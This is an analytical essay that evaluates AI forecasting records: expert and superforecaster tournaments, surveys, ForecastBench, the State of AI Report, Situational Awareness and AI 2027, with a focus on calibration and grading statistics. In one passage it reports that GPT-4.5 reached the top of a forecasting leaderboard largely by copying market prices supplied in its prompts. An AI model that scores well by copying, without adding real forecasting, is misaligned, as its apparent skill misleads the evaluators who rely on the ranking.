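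With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so the data rule out a strong relationship. A moderate one is still possible, because luck adds noise to the accuracy scores. If three quarters of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.12. Everyone was also scored on the same 38 outcomes, so if AI progress had stalled in 2023, different people would have been in the top group.

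The short-range questions could do little to settle the argument about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%, but they put the chance of a benchmark result at 22% and 20%. If the result occurs, the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.1, which is very weak evidence about their disagreement over extinction.

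Karger and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have arisen because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they had no prospect of being embarrassed by the result. That could be true of both sides. But even without this bias, two people can agree about benchmark scores in 2024 and disagree about whether humans could keep control of a much more capable system in 2060. The second question depends partly on how governments and companies would respond, and skill at predicting test scores is little help in predicting that.

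Using a correlation between accuracy and views on risk to judge those views would also have required assuming that people who forecast well over two years forecast well over eighty. Tetlock and three colleagues tested a weaker version of this assumption in a 2023 study of political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time on the topics where specialists had no short-range advantage.

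This is some evidence that forecasters who have proven more accurate over short periods will remain so over longer ones on the same subject. The AI experts' lead on benchmarks might therefore carry over to forecasts of AI capabilities in 2030. But the study was designed around things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons. AI capabilities change quickly, and human extinction has no past cases to learn from.

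Participants can be scored without waiting for 2100 by checking how well they predicted other people's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Part of this relationship may be automatic, which would weaken it as a reason to believe the lower estimates. If most participants give low estimates, someone who assumes that others think as she does will predict their forecasts more accurately when her own estimate is also low. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

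The estimates may depend on the format in which people had to answer. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction, their answers were about a million times lower if they had to state odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. One of the Institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had considered views. A critic replied that the effect could still be very large. Forecasters won't be able to use outcomes to correct such an error for many decades.

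Many more questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, and less than 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't. Other questions will do less to distinguish the two groups' accuracy, whatever happens. For example, both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

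The results for 2030 will also directly test whether the people who were accurate in 2024 stay accurate over eight years. Until then, the tournament gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Some readers relied on those estimates before any question had resolved. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treated the tournament as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, though it warned that the forecasts might be wrong.

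### Later forecasts from the Institute's panels

In July 2025 the Institute reported in a separate study that AI had crossed a threshold relevant to biological weapons early that year. Most of the biosecurity experts in the study had not expected this before 2030. Like the four tournament results, this one suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but it probably adds little independent evidence because it came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

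The Institute now surveys AI forecasters much more often. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts and is due to run for three years. It also includes superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Frequent surveys with short forecast deadlines let researchers measure calibration sooner and see when forecasters change their minds.

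Superforecasters seem to have changed their AGI forecasts considerably. After the 2022 tournament, they gave a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2047. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Because the definitions of AGI and many of the forecasters differ, not all of the increase is a change of mind.

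On at least one AI question, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The panel predicted when a model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters' earlier pessimism about AI benchmarks does not appear on this question, so it may not be a fixed trait. Anyone who concluded from the 2022 results that experts are always the better guide to fast progress would now have to choose between trusting the experts and trusting the faster forecast.

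Some of the panel's questions will be hard to score. One presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and asked forecasters what share of the panel would later choose each. A forecaster who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" is predicting a share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress, and may be almost certain that most will choose "moderate". The Forecasting Research Institute initially presented the answers as probabilities and corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

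Another question, with an earlier deadline, was about the longest task that any model will manage by the end of 2026, again on METR's measure at 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The result will show whether all three groups were too cautious again, but their medians are so close together that we won't learn much from it about which group forecasts best.

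## The 2025 AI forecasting survey and the choice of a best forecaster

Almost all the forecasts in a survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, have already come due, because every question asked about the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and that 421 people remained after filtering. Every question was optional.

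The organisers recruited through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, so the respondents were far from a random sample. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half thought machines would probably do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% thought this would probably happen by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

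For five questions, respondents forecast the best score that any AI would reach on a benchmark. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research tasks, on which an expert's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems, Cybench uses security competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics. For another question, respondents forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, measured as December's revenue times twelve. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

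| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
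| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the RE-Bench outcome comes from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks. Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

The largest miss was on revenue. Respondents forecast only about half the actual figure, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. The organisers were partly at fault because their starting value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at around $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, still well short of the outcome.

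### A good median is not calibration

A group median close to the outcome shows that the middle of the group's guesses was accurate, but not how sure anyone was. Suppose two people forecast 40% on FrontierMath, one with an 80% range of 39.5% to 40.5% and the other with a range of 15% to 75%. Their medians are equally accurate, but only the second range contains the outcome. Over many questions, about 80% of a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the outcome, however far off the medians are.

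Even the median's accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. In December 2024, midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast about 30 points too low, and o3's reported score exceeded that forecast a year early. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% fell between these two, so a different mix of early and late respondents would have moved it.

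On each question, fewer than 40% of respondents added a range. Of the 906 ranges, 77% contained the outcome, close to the 80% that good calibration would give. This is the survey's best evidence of calibration, but it rests on only seven outcomes. For example, all 111 revenue ranges were scored against the same figure, $30.4 billion, and many more of them would have contained the outcome if the companies had grown a little more slowly.

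The overall success rate can also look good when individual respondents are badly calibrated. If three quarters of them gave very wide ranges that always contained the outcome and the rest gave very narrow ones that never did, 75% of the ranges would contain the outcome although nobody was calibrated. Seven questions are too few to check each respondent's calibration. A perfectly calibrated respondent would have all seven outcomes inside her ranges 21% of the time, and four or fewer 15% of the time.

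### Three yes/no questions

The survey also asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI's risk rating for its models would rise in each of four areas. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated these risks from low to critical. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act without human direction) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no answer.

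The Brier score of the three medians is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But even if the three medians had been the right probabilities and the events independent, the medians would have scored worse than 50% answers about 40% of the time.

The result also depends on a disputable ruling on the weapons question. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question because the new framework tracked weapons risks differently. The question eventually resolved "yes". Without it, the median forecasts score 0.14, much better than answering 50% to every question.

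### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the results did not show which group understood AI progress better. On the benchmark questions, the early group's average forecasting score was −0.014 and the later group's was 0.059, where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. Two groups of equal skill would differ by at least that much 39% of the time.

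One reason may be that, as in the 2022 tournament, people with different long-range views can expect similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AI will take decades to reach human level. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about the abilities that matter.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machines, which "would naively indicate" that the world is on track for 2030. The inference is naive because respondents who expected a later date were just as accurate. The survey also provides very little evidence about people who expect such machines after 2040, since hardly any took part.

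### Whether the winner is the best forecaster

The organisers ranked 413 respondents. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, came third. She reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had predicted revenue of $17 billion. She could still come third with errors of that size because other respondents had made large errors too.

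A forecaster's rank also depends on when they answered. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but eighth of the 138 who forecast before o3. His colleague Jonas Vollmer, who forecast after it, came tenth overall. Both are among the staff who agreed to share their names. The project's staff did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern about technology. Colleagues who discuss AI every day probably had similar reasons for those answers, so their high ranks are not independent successes.

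Luck affects who tops a ranking more than it affects a comparison of two people. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes/no questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant. He explains this result with a simpler case in which every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster then has a total squared error of exactly 25, and lower scores are better. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. One who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected score of 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. With three standard deviations of luck, either contestant scores about 23 and beats the perfect forecaster.

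Small errors in probabilities worsen a forecaster's score only slightly on average, because the average penalty grows with the square of the error. The luck that these errors introduce into the score grows in proportion to the error, so when errors are small, its effect is large compared with the penalty. In a large field, many forecasters have a chance to benefit from that luck. Aldous contrasts this with sport, where a mistake nearly always hurts the player rather than helping.

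The problem is worse with fewer questions, and the AI Digest survey had only ten resolved questions. Suppose 413 people each say 40% or 60% at random on ten questions whose true probabilities are all 50%. On average, 156 of them will beat a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. This example doesn't estimate how much luck affected the survey's ranking, because the survey asked mostly about quantities and its respondents differed more in skill.

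Aldous also tried a version in which half the contestants always gave probabilities that were too high and the other half always gave ones that were too low. When about as many events happened as the true probabilities implied, one of the most accurate contestants usually won. When unusually many or few events happened, contestants whose errors were in that direction could win by luck. A tendency to predict fast progress may likewise explain the experts' lead on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

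In Aldous's simulations, finishing first was better evidence of skill when even the best forecasters made sizeable errors, as the best AI forecasters probably do. But the simulated contests had ten times as many questions as the survey.

### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks forecasters on far more questions. It issues 500 yes/no questions every two weeks, half built from data series such as inflation and half taken from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Because the questions are about future events, ForecastBench largely avoids leaking information about the outcomes to the models, a problem that Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) find in other tests in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They also warn that success on a benchmark may not carry over to real-world forecasting,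 which still applies to ForecastBench.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that a system from Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though the two were statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts.

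Both sides compared AI with people, but market questions also come with a price that any forecaster can copy. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5 had reached the top of the AI ranking on market questions largely by copying the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

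If all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each of theirs leaves the ranking unchanged, so those who copy the market keep their advantage. The subtraction does show whether the leader has improved on the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, compared 527 entries with the market in this way. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored demonstrably better after correction for multiple comparisons.

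### Correcting for many comparisons

If 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market, a test that wrongly finds an advantage 2.5% of the time would identify about 13 of them as better. Most entries in ForecastBench were clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might have been as good. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that looked better than the market, and chance alone should produce about two among 90.

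Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is meant to keep the share of false findings among all reported findings to 5%. An entry's p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the entry's if it had no real advantage. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit. The limit is 5%/527, or 0.0095%, for the smallest, twice that for the next, and so on. The procedure accepts every entry up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Cassi's p-value was 0.4%, the superforecasters' was 1.7% and the next was 3.5%. All three are far above their limits, and the procedure accepts none of the entries.

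This test was not sensitive enough to identify an outstanding forecaster if there was only one. Dominus estimated the p-values by redrawing each entry's questions 2,000 times, so the smallest possible value was 0.05%. The procedure could not accept any entry unless at least six had that value. More redraws would fix this, but Cassi, with a p-value of 0.4%, would still be very unlikely to pass.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters also deserve an uncorrected test, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose reputation predates ForecastBench, but much less convincing for Cassi. The Institute named Cassi's system because it led the same leaderboard, so its good results there had already helped to select it.

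### Checking the 442

The test compared the 442 with a newer market price than the one they were given, although Dominus describes them as scoring worse than the price they were handed. According to Bastani and colleagues, the prices in the prompts are typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due. ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the due date, which no forecaster was given. On 3,175 questions where Dominus knew both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market, and with enough questions the test would class it as significantly worse.

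Dominus also compares 273 leaderboard entries with each price, without testing for significance. Of these, 88% did no better than the newer price and 75% did no better than the older one. The 75% is a fairer estimate of how many failed to improve on the price available to them. Some of the 527 entries may not have seen any price, since ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without one. Many entries are also the same model with different instructions, so the 442 failures are not independent.

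Dominus was right to count only resolved questions. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark scored open market questions against the crowd's current forecast, which would favour anyone who copied the crowd.

The main finding still holds after these corrections. When ForecastBench gave its own models the price, their median score rose from 51.5 to 68.1 on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

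*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It measures how much a forecast improves the log score of a prediction that already uses the market price. For leading AI models, the gain was about 0.001 per question and did not increase between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, reaching a likelihood ratio of 2.7 takes 1,000 independent questions. For superforecasters, the gain was about 0.09, enough to reach a ratio of 10 after 26 questions.

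The evidence for the superforecasters comes from the one round in 2024. On its 57 resolved market questions, their median had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. The 95% interval for their advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.035, but it would include zero if their advantages on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.02. The Institute plans a new round for autumn 2026.

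The superforecasters' ForecastBench index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and the outcomes had not changed. It fell because ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty and then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, which had risen. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with an AI system's August score would therefore show a human lead that had disappeared from the leaderboard by August.

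Rankings are more dependable for choosing a group than a single winner. Dominus reports that, in the Institute's own check, about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed there. Someone who wants good forecasts could take the median of several top-quarter entries and compare it with the market price on new questions.

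## Published AI predictions graded without probabilities

ForecastBench requires a probability for every question, but most people who publish predictions about AI only say what will happen. One exception in *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated claims, is Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so he gets a Brier score of 0.36 on that question. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and the reviewer ruled this "mostly false". We can't calculate a Brier score for his prediction because he didn't give a probability and the reviewer didn't give a clear true or false verdict.

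### The State of AI Report's 69 forecasts

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, industry and politics, has ended each edition since 2018 with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. By their count, 33 of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

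None of the predictions came with a probability, so whether 48% is a good result depends on how likely the authors thought the predictions were. The table shows three possibilities, each assuming that they thought every prediction was equally likely.

| Probability the authors had in mind | Hits to expect from 69 | Brier score with 33 hits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 0.33 | Far too cautious |
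| 50% | 34 or 35 | 0.25 | Well calibrated |
| 90% | 62 | 0.43 | Severely overconfident |

If the authors meant 90%, chance could not explain why only 33 of the 69 predictions came true. Even with an average correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes, 33 would be more than five standard deviations too few. But the authors might have been excellent forecasters who privately gave 90% to the 33 predictions that came true and 10% to the other 36, for a Brier score of 0.01. Because the predictions were published without probabilities, the record would look the same in either case.

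The State of AI Report describes most of its predictions as "low base-rate events", such as a particular acquisition collapsing. That would suggest probabilities well below 50%, although people usually publish predictions they think are likely. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an outside review, disagreed, saying that the ten predictions for the following year "mostly seem like matters of course". Only two of the ten fully came true. If each had had an 80% chance and the events were independent, the probability of two or fewer coming true would have been about one in 13,000.

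The missing probabilities also make it impossible to measure resolution. In a July 2026 analysis of the older predictions, those about industry scored 75% with half credit, while those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%. If the authors had been more confident about industry, that would be a sign of knowledge. If they were equally confident about everything, they were overconfident about deals and governments, or too cautious about companies. (With ten predictions about industry and four on each of the other two topics, the difference may also be luck.)

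### Partial credit and generous hits

The hit rate depends heavily on how the grader counts partial hits. Counting them in full raises the overall rate from 48% to 67%. The latest ten predictions include two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their rate can be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

Several of the latest partial hits went to predictions that needed two things to happen. One was that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December, but the court made no such ruling. Another was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some elections in November 2026. The authors awarded a partial hit before the elections. They also put this prediction first among the eleven successes selected for State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got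 Right*.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives a short reason for every verdict, and some of the full hits look generously graded. In 2021 the authors predicted that an image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% on a standard test with a tenth of the record holder's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They counted MaxViT as a hit, although it scored 89.53% and had about a fifth of the parameters. They also predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the American top ten or Spotify's list of the year's top hits, and part of their evidence was a song that reached number 27 in Germany. The following year's edition changed a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip maker to "acquires or builds", despite a stated policy of never editing the original wording.

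Regrading all three as misses would lower the hit rate only from 48% to 43%, so partial credit matters more. The authors also graded some predictions strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and never changed the grade, even though chips were central to American export controls by 2022.

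### Four gradings of one essay

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is harder to grade because it has no list of predictions at the end, so each grader must first decide which sentences are forecasts. Aschenbrenner has said that he tries to tell "the modal story", meaning the most likely course of events, and he seldom says how likely it is. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, a phrase that could mean 15% or 60%.

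AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) reports the conclusions of a group of friends who read Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* together a year after it came out. The finance blogger Philipp Dubach graded the essay in May 2026 (*Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*) and published revised grades in August (*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Edison's *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) grades eight claims and lists the conditions under which the verdicts would change.

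| Grading | Claims examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Friday, autumn 2025 | Dated claims, in the order of the essay | No total; trend forecasts not "particularly wrong", several claims ambiguous |
| Dubach, May 2026 | Sixteen, on technology and politics | Eight confirmed, eight falsified |
| Edison, June 2026 | Eight | Three on track, one wrong, two open, two too early to grade |
| Dubach, August 2026 | Largely the same as in May | No total; technology mostly right or on track, politics mostly unfulfilled so far |

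The totals differ partly because the graders divided the same material differently. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take over AI development in a national project by 2027 or 2028. Edison treats this as one prediction that is still open. Dubach's May version splits the political programme into parts, including a voluntary merger of the AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls, and counts each as falsified. In August Dubach called many of these "prescriptions" and said the political verdict was provisional because some deadlines are years away. A recommendation that nobody followed isn't a failed forecast, so the May total may overstate how many political forecasts failed.

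Dubach's grading may also be too generous on technology. He counts as a success a forecast by the chip maker AMD, which Aschenbrenner had only cited, that the market for AI accelerators would reach $400 billion in 2027. His evidence is that AMD later repeated the forecast and announced a bigger one for 2030. Aschenbrenner had also argued against building computing clusters in the Gulf states, and Dubach credits him with foresight because they were built there anyway.

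Edison's one "wrong" verdict depends on how one reads the essay. Aschenbrenner expected open-source AI to fade while American companies kept their advantage. Edison estimated that the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind by mid-2026. Aschenbrenner was right on the narrow reading that the very best models would stay proprietary. Edison chose the broader reading because the essay's case for guarding AI models as state secrets depends on it. A commenter accepted that this was a miss, but not a clear one.

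Edison rated three of Aschenbrenner's eight claims "on track", but none of the three had been settled by June. One was that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. AGI Friday had judged this true for homework and exams and ambiguous otherwise. The other two were about growth in computing power and in spending, and would probably both turn out right or both turn out wrong. Aschenbrenner's score could therefore be counted as three out of eight, three out of the four claims with a verdict, or zero if only settled claims count as right.

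Dubach nevertheless calls the technology forecasts "unusually well calibrated". Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happen, so forecasts without probabilities can't be well or badly calibrated. They may still have been accurate, and some were impressive. The essay anticipated models that spend much longer thinking about hard problems, and OpenAI released the first one a few months later.

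### The $100 billion revenue forecast

Graders can disagree about the essay's revenue forecast even though it has a number and a date. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025 or 2026 AI would "drive $100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies", and elsewhere sketched an annualised rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Edison left revenue out of the table but said it was well behind the forecast, citing spring reports of about $25 billion a year for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. Counting the forecast as wrong would have raised the number of misses from one to two.

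Those figures were soon out of date. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The Business Times reported the same month that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). The two companies' combined annualised revenue had therefore reached $100 billion at most two months after mid-year. By October Anthropic was at $81 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, had put OpenAI near $70 billion.

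Aschenbrenner never defined the revenues in his forecast, so it could look prescient, slightly early or wrong depending on the definition used. If the forecast was about the industry's total, it was almost exactly right. If it was about a single company, it had not come true by early October, although the looser deadline of 2026 had not passed. If "annual revenues" means money received over a full year, an annualised rate is not enough to grade the forecast.

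The returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund can't settle these disputes, because they depended on which shares rose, when they rose, and how much borrowing the fund could survive. Dubach points out that chip and gas-turbine shares did well, while a bet Aschenbrenner had described, on real interest rates rising above 10%, had not paid off by May, when real rates were still near 2%. The fund could profit from chips whether or not the US government nationalised the AI companies.

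### AI 2027 at 65% of the forecast pace

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the story's authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was "roughly 65%" as fast as in the story, and that most of the other predictions were on pace.

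The 65% measures how fast things moved relative to the predictions, not the share of predictions that came true. A score of 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored 15 predictions, grouped them by subject and averaged the groups, which gives 58% or 66% depending on the type of average. Without grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They prefer the lower figures, even though these make their own forecasts look less accurate, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

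The choice of average affects the date Lifland and Kokotajlo extrapolate. The story has 21 months between April 2025 and January 2027, when the final acceleration begins. At 65% of the story's pace, those months become 32 and the acceleration begins in December 2027. At 75%, it begins in August 2027. They also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this they get mid-2028.

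The grade for a single prediction can depend just as much on the grader's decisions. *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Its authors count Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best actual result, or 19% of the predicted gain. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gives the same model 80%, or 62% of the gain. The higher scores in that review come from letting a model make many attempts in parallel and choose among them, and a commenter doubted that they should count.

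The same review concludes that the predictions in *AI 2027* for August 2025 came true in September, late by "weeks, not months". Commenters replied that the story was only four or five months old at the time, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted. One put the shortfall at a third or more. The review also had to compare a prediction about OSWorld, the test of computer use, with scores on a revised version of the test. OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the old version and 31% on the new one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one.

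Sometimes the original prediction is itself in dispute. METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete were moving at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published graph, which contained an error. The authors had also since decided that their early-2025 estimate of how much AI speeds up software research was too high. One of them explained in a reply on the AI blog Second Thoughts that the low score on this measure came mostly from that revision, not from slow growth. The same author noted that an 80% score for money averages OpenAI's revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with its valuation, which was behind.

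### Whether 65% is a bad result

Progress at 65% of the story's pace is evidence of poor calibration only if the authors thought such slow progress was unlikely. If they gave a 40% chance to progress at that pace or slower, the result was ordinary, but if they gave it 3%, they were probably overconfident. The grading doesn't include this probability. The authors have said that the story was faster than their median forecast when they published it, so they at least thought a slower pace was more likely than not.

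Stories built from the most likely next step also tend to run too fast, as commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out, because a step can be delayed by much more time than it can save. Suppose a story has five steps, each most likely to take four months but averaging six because of occasional long delays. The story lasts 20 months, while the real events take 30 on average, so progress will typically look about 67% as fast as predicted even if the author understood every step perfectly. Lifland replied that the authors had mostly not calculated the most likely outcome at each point, and had also aimed for a plausible story overall.

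A calibrated author should expect parts of a story to turn out wrong. If the story has ten independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening, the most likely version includes all ten, but the chance that all ten happen is less than 3%, and on average three won't.

Most of *AI 2027* has no numbers, so its authors could only judge whether reality resembled those parts. They graded themselves down on competition because they had imagined rivals three to nine months behind the leader, when the real gap was two months at most. They admitted that their description of how companies train models to follow rules was "an easy one", since it was already true when they published it. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that no one can grade claims about whether a model is truly aligned with its makers' intentions until something goes wrong.

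The story's 2025 chapters are also its least distinctive. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* did not expect events to diverge significantly from the story until the start of 2027. Accuracy about 2025 is therefore only weak evidence for the authors' views over their critics'.

### Predictions that can't fail

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, divides the AI 2027 story into 53 predictions, whereas the story's own authors graded 15 numbers. In April 2026 it listed 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. It reports that 27 of the 53 (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. Only 26% are confirmed. Leaving out the 22 that are emerging or not yet testable would raise the 51% to 87%.

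The tracker has no category for false predictions. It marks a prediction "behind" if the deadline passes, and can still confirm it later. It marks a prediction "ahead" if the event happens early. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI does something similar in the story. That prediction showed good foresight about what AI would be able to do, but a forecast's timing is just as wrong when the event comes a year early as when it comes a year late.

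Ignoring wrong dates can make a good forecasting record look perfect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander says of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "He got it all right", and then lists exceptions. The scenario predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The scenario was still remarkable, but an investor relying on its dates would have been more than a year late on both events.

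### What detailed stories are good for

Lifland defends detailed scenarios in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a future in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are valuable even if each is unlikely. Someone who says only that there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2028 gives others nothing to check until then. *AI 2027* could be checked against events within a year. Revenue was ahead of its story, valuations were behind, and the leading companies were much closer together than it had assumed.

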